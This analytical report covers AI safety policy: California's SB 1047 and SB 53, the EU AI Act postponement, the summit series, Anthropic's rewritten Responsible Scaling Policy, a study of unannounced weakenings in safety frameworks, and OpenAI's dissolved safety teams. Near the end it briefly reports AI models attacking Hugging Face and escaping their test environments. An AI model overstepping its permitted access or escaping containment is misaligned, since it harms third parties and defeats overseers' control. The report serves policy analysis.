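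The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said that it applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, and that it lacked a basis in evidence about what AI systems can do. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, complained in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the governor had overridden the public, an outcome Olson would predict.

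Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, and Wiener based Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The new bill no longer made developers liable for the harm their models cause, and legislators cut it further in the last weeks before the vote, according to the analysis "to address opposition concerns".

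| | Earlier in 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Reporting of stolen or altered model weights | If it could create a safety risk | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Only employees who work on critical risks |

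Wiener's office told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's staff, technology companies, advocates and academics had taken part in the discussions, but would not say who had asked for which cuts. The bill then passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, with support from labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom credited the experts' report and praised the bill's balance between safety and innovation. Yet his main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its full duties only on rich companies. The two bills differ far more in what they would cost developers. In Newsom's defence, a badly drawn threshold does less damage in a law that requires companies to publish documents than in one that makes them liable for harm. New York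 also reduced what its bill could cost developers. Its legislature had approved fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, but the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 caps them at $3 million.

### What counts as regulatory capture

Many critics would call SB 53 an example of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

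Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, a developer may suggest what a law should contain by publishing its own safety framework or joining voluntary commitments like those made to the White House in 2023. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them.

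Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none, but most did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed the older fear that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. The interviewers had shown the experts a list of methods and asked which mattered most, so the counts reflect which methods the experts consider important, not how well each one works.

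Industry clearly influenced SB 53, but it is less clear that the result goes against the public interest. Someone who thinks the alternative was a second veto could consider the final law a success. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews.

### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties set to start in stages. The rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and most of these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

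The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 on the grounds that the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet named enforcement authorities. This is a serious reason, because a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must show that the software is accurate, and without a standard it cannot know which tests would satisfy an inspector. But Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists reducing the regulatory burden among the aims of the amendments, alongside addressing implementation problems. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a less authoritative source, reports that AI in machinery escaped double regulation after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

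The technical and political explanations may overlap. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested in early 2024 that some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. If so, an industry could help delay the standards and then cite their absence as a reason to delay the law. But one remark is weak evidence that this happened.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

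The international summits changed their theme within little more than two years.

| Summit | Emphasis | Who signed the main statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ten countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, access and sustainability | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain |
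| New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic and social benefits, especially for poorer countries | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had different reasons. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The Indian hosts wanted a larger share of AI's benefits for countries that had little part in building it. All three positions are coherent, but a statement that satisfied them all would have to be vague.

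The text from the New Delhi summit had the most signatories of any in the series, but it contained only voluntary measures, and the head of the American delegation said there that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The earlier summits' statements were not binding either, so the summits mainly lost a shared focus on catastrophic risk, rather than any power to prevent it.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

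Some advocates care mainly about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfakes, and others about catastrophes it might cause. Many in the first group think that talk of human extinction distracts from their concerns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and gives reasons to doubt several of them. For example, talk of extinction may not have caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the boom.

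In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms. In three online experiments, they randomly assigned a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or described its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were still more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

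This is good evidence that individuals do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. But reading a few headlines influences people much less than years of news coverage, and legislators and funders do have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show whether institutions get distracted.

The institutional record does not clearly support or contradict this view. Newsom signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, so the debate over catastrophe had not crowded them out. In Europe, most of the duties that legislators postponed concern present harms, while the dates for rules on the most powerful general-purpose models did not change. Missing standards are a more likely cause of the delay than talk of extinction.

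### States, Congress and national security

American advocates also disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A national law would protect people in states without their own rules, but a weak one could override the strongest state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override certain state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

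Industry has lost some of these fights. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The ban threatened rules on child safety and fraud as well as rules for frontier models, so groups with different worries had reason to oppose it. They may find it easier to unite against such a ban than behind a particular safety law. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

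National security arguments can help or harm AI safety. They have won support in both parties for limits on selling advanced chips to China, but experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly cite the supposed "arms race" with China to argue against regulation. Restricting chips may also make it harder to reach the international agreement many safety advocates want on slowing AI development. Groups that worry about surveillance also have reason to be wary of these arguments. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it directed the institute towards crime and national security and away from bias.

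### After the 2026 midterm elections

American interest in AI has not declined in the four years since the release of ChatGPT, although Downs's cycle suggests that it would. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. However, the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and a voter who objects to a data centre's use of electricity and water may have no view on biological weapons.

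*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The Democrat Lori Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The original bill would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Her revised outline would let stricter state laws stand and add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

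Divisions remain. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

### Narrow laws as a first step

Defenders of compromise argue that passing a modest law does more good than failing to pass an ambitious one, and that legislators can strengthen the law later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, described its transparency rules to the San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy" that could guide later regulation. Published safety policies might also help courts decide what reasonable care means, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* in Transformer. But the same article points out that, without audits, an employee would probably have to speak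 up for the state to learn that a company had broken its own policy.

Some later laws have gone further. Illinois adopted an AI audit law in 2026, the year after California dropped audits from SB 53. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also banned further uses of AI and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. The National Law Review therefore warned companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause in regulation.

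Colorado is a less encouraging example. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The EU has so far only postponed its high-risk duties. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the duties then apply, the delay will have served its supporters' stated purpose.

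## Do rewritten safety policies show learning or retreat?

A company that rewrites its safety policy may be improving it, just as a government that postpones a safety law may be preparing it properly. The first safety frameworks had to be partly guesswork because nobody yet knew how to test models for the dangers those frameworks covered. A developer that never changed its framework would be ignoring years of evidence, including evidence that some of its rules wasted effort.

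Critics reply that a company wanting to escape a promise can always claim to have learned something. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for comparing these two views, because in February 2026 the company withdrew the policy's central promise and published its reasons at length.

### What Anthropic says it learned

When Anthropic wrote the policy in September 2023, its models did little more than chat. The policy set capability thresholds and matched each with a package of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above for later.

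Anthropic (2026) reports mixed results from this approach. The company credits the policy for its filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, which are part of the ASL-3 safeguards it switched on in May 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic had hoped that a model would cross one of its thresholds clearly enough to persuade governments and rivals to act too. Instead, its models reached what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful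 models are available by the time they end.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, adds that rigid rules can misdirect effort. To reach ASL-3, Anthropic focused on a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that it neglected more basic security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

In Karnofsky's account, the higher levels had a worse effect. Staff generally understood ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed hackers. He thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the relevant threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that no model had. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a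 result.

This argument explains how a weaker promise could make a company safer. Suppose Larkfield would have to stop work for two years if a ratio crossed 2.0, and its testers measure 2.0, with a plausible range from 1.7 to 2.4. The testers then have a strong reason to look for flaws in the test. If the only consequence were a public report, they could more easily publish the figure as they found it, but Larkfield would have no duty to act on it.

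Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change how a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, but a weaker reason to drop the requirements that apply once it has. Anthropic justifies dropping those requirements mainly with an argument about its rivals.

### From a pause to a plan

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this to mean that it would pause alone if necessary. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the policy always contained an exception. In the first version, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer about to pass a threshold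 without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. Stronger measures, such as security against state-backed thieves, are now recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while careless developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

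Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
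- **All close competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. This promise does not necessarily include a delay.

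These promises do not cover a close race with one careless rival, where pressure should be greatest according to the competition view. They also do not cover a race with a secretive rival. If four competitors were about to build highly capable models, and three published convincing safety arguments but the fourth published nothing, Anthropic would not have strong evidence about every competitor and so would have no duty to delay. Williams and Freund describe the change as a lower starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong protection and reserve the right to weaken it because of rivals. Now it promises less and will do more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

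Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment (getting models to behave as intended), safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. Karnofsky thinks a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, which the requirements for the higher safety levels were not. Anthropic's early completion of one goal in October 2026 is mild evidence for his view.

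Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all its released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the report's conclusions.

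### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives outsiders somewhat more power. The Trust can now request an external review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version. But Anthropic used to promise the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly redacted version.

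Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research became more concrete. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat it as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. This looks like learning, because staff can check more easily than before whether the threshold has been crossed.

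Another revision by Anthropic made its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons easier to meet in one respect and apparently harder in another. Version 3.0 required a model to "significantly help" a capable team cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.4, harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The text alone doesn't show whether a model will now cross the threshold sooner or later.

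### A better policy and a broken promise

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and actually do so, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the danger it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

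They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken its promise by releasing a dangerous model, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Acknowledging the danger and defending the release in a Risk Report will cause less alarm. They also fear that other companies will drop their pause commitments without adopting the new reports. They think Anthropic could have made more commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals.

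The best-documented criticism comes from thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but objects that people had relied on them. He quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic found the conditions for a pause unclear and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called them "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

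The two assessments conflict less than their tone suggests. Williams and Freund mainly ask whether the new policy is better than the alternatives, while thezvi mainly asks what a company owes to people who trusted the old one. Habryka answers both questions. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also wants people to hold the company to account for having made the promise. Recruits and supporters had already given Anthropic their goodwill because of that promise, much as Larkfield had already received its $50 million when it broke its own promise.

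Chris Painter of METR likes the new reports, but worries that without a fixed point at which Anthropic must stop, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. That would be the normalisation of deviance, and a series of honest Risk Reports might record it without stopping it. thezvi has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost.

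### Counting the changes

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks and examined successive versions from the two developers that revised theirs during the study. Some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Sam Coggins and others, whom Barkett and colleagues cite, analysed OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and concluded in their title that it "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". However, an analysis of one version of one company's policy cannot show whether OpenAI used to promise more or whether the industry is retreating.

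In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute made the first systematic comparison of developers' safety frameworks over time. Zhu collected the public versions from all twelve developers that published a framework after the Seoul summit. Seven had issued at least two labelled versions. Across twelve revisions by these seven, Zhu compared each commitment in the older text with its counterpart in the newer one, producing 710 coded commitments.

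A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly they must act, what they must disclose or what follows from a result. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section, while the other 76 strengthened one.

| Developer (revisions traced) | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
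|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2) | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI (1) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta (1) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft (1) | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver (1) | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI (4) | 43 | 23 | 22 |

(The first two columns add up to 307, one more than the total in Zhu's text.) The result does not depend on any single developer, since the share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% whichever one is left out.

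The 306 changes exclude 173 entirely new commitments. Counting each of these as a strengthening would reduce the share of weakenings from 75% to 48%. Neither figure measures safety, because losing a commitment to pause counts the same as losing a reporting detail. Dropping a useless test also counts as a weakening, even if staff then use the time better. Zhu's count therefore shows that developers mostly loosened their existing commitments when they revised them. Both retreat and Karnofsky's kind of learning would produce this pattern.

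### Changes that nobody announced

Zhu mainly asked whether readers could learn about the changes from what the developers published about each revision. Suppose Larkfield raises its limit from one forbidden answer per thousand attempts to three. If its changelog reports the new limit, the change is announced. If it reports only that Larkfield "updated its safeguard requirements", the change is partially announced, because readers learn which kind of commitment changed but not how. If it does not mention the safeguards at all, the change is silent. Zhu's strict measure of silent changes includes partially announced ones, while the lenient measure excludes them.

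Eight of the twelve revisions came with a published account, and the four by xAI did not. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, including additions, of which 64% were silent by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

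Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was long but left out many of the changes. The company published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, its largest. By the strict measure, readers could not identify 58 of the 86 material changes from the explanation, which did not mention 27 of them at all. One of those 27 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

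Developers were also less open about weakenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks decoupling explains this better than structural secrecy does. If division of labour kept some changes from the people who write the changelog, it should affect weakenings and strengthenings equally. But we would expect an organisation that keeps up appearances for outsiders to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu does not infer that anyone hid changes deliberately, since the people who write the changelog may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures. Structural secrecy may still explain the partially announced changes, because people often describe a revision by its themes and lose sight of the individual commitments.

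The new commitments fit this explanation less well. A company concerned with appearances should advertise these most, yet 62% were silent by the strict measure. When they are counted with the strengthenings, about 60% of favourable changes were silent, and the gap with weakenings falls from 18 percentage points to 10. Weakenings were still silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions with an account. But changes within a revision are not independent, so these eight revisions provide less evidence than the hundreds of changes in them suggest.

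The coding also has limits. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the texts independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether a change was announced or partially announced, where two of them fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. Zhu also decided in advance to count changes in both directions as weakenings. Without those mixed changes, the share of weakenings falls to 70%.

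The main limitation of Zhu's comparison is that it covers only the policies' texts. A developer can loosen its wording without changing its tests, or keep the wording and stop testing properly. Zhu proposes that laws should require developers to list every material change and say whether it tightens or loosens the policy. California already requires them to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change, but a company can do that without listing what it changed.

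### Safety findings or rivals' moves

Barkett and colleagues suggest using the timing of revisions to test whether developers are learning or drifting. Revisions should follow new safety information, such as a test result or an accident, if developers are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are drifting. Drift should also make the wording more permissive and further entrench clauses about competitors, while learning should lead developers to qualify their thresholds or make them stricter.

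Individual cases support both explanations. Anthropic moved its exception for rivals' conduct from a footnote to the centre of its policy, and OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025, as the drift explanation predicts. OpenAI later began to rewrite its framework after its models attacked Hugging Face, which fits the learning explanation. But such examples are easy to find after the event. Karnofsky also claims to have learned that some commitments should be looser, which complicates the prediction about wording. If a company can learn this, a more permissive policy is not enough to show drift.

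Barkett and colleagues leave the test to future research. Zhu, who thanks Barkett for early discussions, has supplied part of the data by coding the direction of each change, but did not match the revisions with safety findings or rivals' moves. The test still needs a dated list of those findings and moves, preferably compiled by someone who does not know when the revisions took place. Barkett's group would also add the public testimony of former employees to the list.

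Timing alone may not be enough to tell learning from retreat, because rivals release models so often. If they release ten important models a year at random times, about 80% of days fall within sixty days after a release, so we would expect about ten of Zhu's twelve revisions to fall in that window by chance. Some events also increase commercial pressure and change the facts about risk at the same time, such as a rival's release of a model that gives help with pathogens without safeguards.

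Comparing what a developer changed with what prompted the change would help distinguish learning from retreat. A developer that revises only its biological threshold after a biological test proves misleading appears to be learning. If it instead responds to a rival taking the lead by loosening whichever rules would delay its next release, it appears to be retreating.

Researchers would also need to know when a company decided on a change, because publication can come much later. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before the company published it. A rival's release in early 2026 therefore cannot explain the idea's origin, though it might explain why the board finally approved it. Developers could supply this evidence by publishing, with each revision, when someone first proposed each change and what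 finding or event prompted it.

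## Are separate safety teams safer than safety work merged into development?

When a company breaks up a safety team, its managers say that safety experts achieve more alongside the engineers who build the models. Critics say that the company has got rid of people who could slow it down, and companies that loosen a safety policy meet the same suspicion. OpenAI has broken up three safety-related teams since 2023 and, according to the Financial Times, a fourth. Microsoft and Meta closed similar teams in 2023.

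Whether safety staff work in a separate team matters less than it seems, because it does not determine whom they answer to. A safety function is independent if it does not report to the managers whose deadlines it can delay. A separate team that reports to the head of product is not independent, but a tester who sits among the engineers can be if someone outside the project decides her pay and promotion.

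### The case for each arrangement

A separate safety team finds it easier to refuse a launch. Suppose Larkfield's engineers and testers share a manager whose bonus depends on a launch in June, and in May the testers find a fault that would take two months to fix. Research on self-serving judgement suggests that this manager will sincerely consider the fault less serious than an outsider would. A separate head of testing would have no stake in the June launch.

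A separate team can also notice dangers that arise only when a model's abilities are combined. Larkfield's biology group might find that a model gives amateurs some help with pathogens, but not enough to reach the threshold. Its cybersecurity group might find that the same model can break into badly protected websites, also below the threshold. Neither group would delay the release, but someone who read both results might realise that the model could get an amateur past a supplier's checks on who may buy dangerous materials. The Next Web criticises OpenAI on these grounds for dividing its Preparedness work by subject, which in its view left no single team with an overview of the risks.

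The policy writer Dean Ball made the opposite case in May 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*. He thinks a team that acts as an internal regulator creates an "us against them" split, and that engineers and managers then discount even the team's justified warnings. He also thinks a team remote from most of a complex system will miss some of that system's risks. He adds that safety research and product research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and then made ChatGPT useful to the public.

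Ball draws on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that safety departments preoccupied with counting violations and incidents turn safety from a duty of the people doing the work into "bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people". One of Ball's examples, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, fits this argument well. On the day it exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people, executives were aboard to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. That record covered injuries such as falls and crushed fingers, and had little to do with the risk of a blowout.

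Ball's main example from AI is weaker. In February 2024 Google's Gemini model produced historically absurd pictures. Ball blames safety and ethics work gone wrong, but he does not show that a separate team caused the problem. He also concedes that some central oversight is essential. His argument therefore supports moving most safety work into development, but leaves open who should be able to stop a release.

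### Four teams at OpenAI

| Team | Existed | Task | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Other research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Other teams |
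| Preparedness | From October 2023; its end in July 2026 is disputed | Testing for catastrophic risks | Subject leads under the head of safety |

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over those four years. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team's share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

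The wording of the promise makes a breach hard to prove. OpenAI could have saved most of the computing power for the final year, and the team lasted only ten months. The promised amount was also fixed while the company grew. If a developer owns 10,000 chips when it makes such a promise and 100,000 two years later, the promised 2,000 chips fall from 20% of its computing power to 2%. But the refused requests suggest that OpenAI gave the team too few resources before dissolving it.

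Leike's account supports this. When he resigned, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and wanted far more of the company's effort to go into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

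Ball saw Leike's demand that OpenAI become a "safety-first" company as an example of the officious attitude he thought separate teams encourage. A reader's comment under Hyperdimensional's essay reasonably objects that Superalignment was a research project and did not inspect anyone's work or hold up any product. A company does not usually protect long-term research by scattering the researchers among groups with nearer deadlines. Three months after the team closed, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) were still at OpenAI. He described individuals giving up one by one. Kokotajlo had himself resigned in protest, and OpenAI published no count of its own.

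OpenAI's AGI Readiness team broke up when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. He said he wanted more independence, found it hard to publish on everything he considered important while working at such a prominent company, and felt he had done much of what he came to do. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute this. His departure is therefore poor evidence that the company silenced an inconvenient adviser, though OpenAI distributed his team's work instead of replacing him.

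OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may not belong on a list of safety teams. Data Phoenix describes its job as explaining the company's mission to staff and the public, although it was also supposed to check that internal operations matched that mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

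OpenAI's Preparedness team came closest to the internal watchdog that Ball and Dekker criticise. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) lists the team's subjects as persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy or adapt themselves. The team had at least three heads in less than three years. Aleksander Madry moved to other research in 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up the post in 2025 to become an intern in a healthcare group. Dylan Scandinaro later joined from Anthropic to lead the team.

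In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The Financial Times linked the disputed break-up of Preparedness later that month to a drive to cut secondary projects, and reported that Scandinaro would focus on self-improving AI. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes the company's denial, which named Saachi Jain as the head of safety who oversees the work. OpenAI does not appear to have changed the arrangement since.

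Even if Preparedness still exists as a team, it is no longer separate from the managers it might need to delay, because Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety. The reorganisation also came at a bad time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from the safety and alignment teams that summer. It also cites a Wired report that the alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation just as models were escaping their test environments.

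A company may merge its safety team into development for reasons other than hostility to safety. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that OpenAI also broke up its robotics team in November 2026 and divided the staff between research and product groups. Altman had been urging employees to give up "side quests" as the company prepared to sell shares. A company that merges most of its specialist teams is not singling out safety, although treating catastrophic risk as a side quest would be worrying in itself.

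OpenAI has tried both arrangements. In 2024, when it had a separate Preparedness team, the company allowed one week to test GPT-4o. In September 2026, with safety under a research leader, it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because testers had found safety problems. Comparing the two decisions favours merging, but the Hugging Face attack came between them and probably mattered more than the reporting lines.

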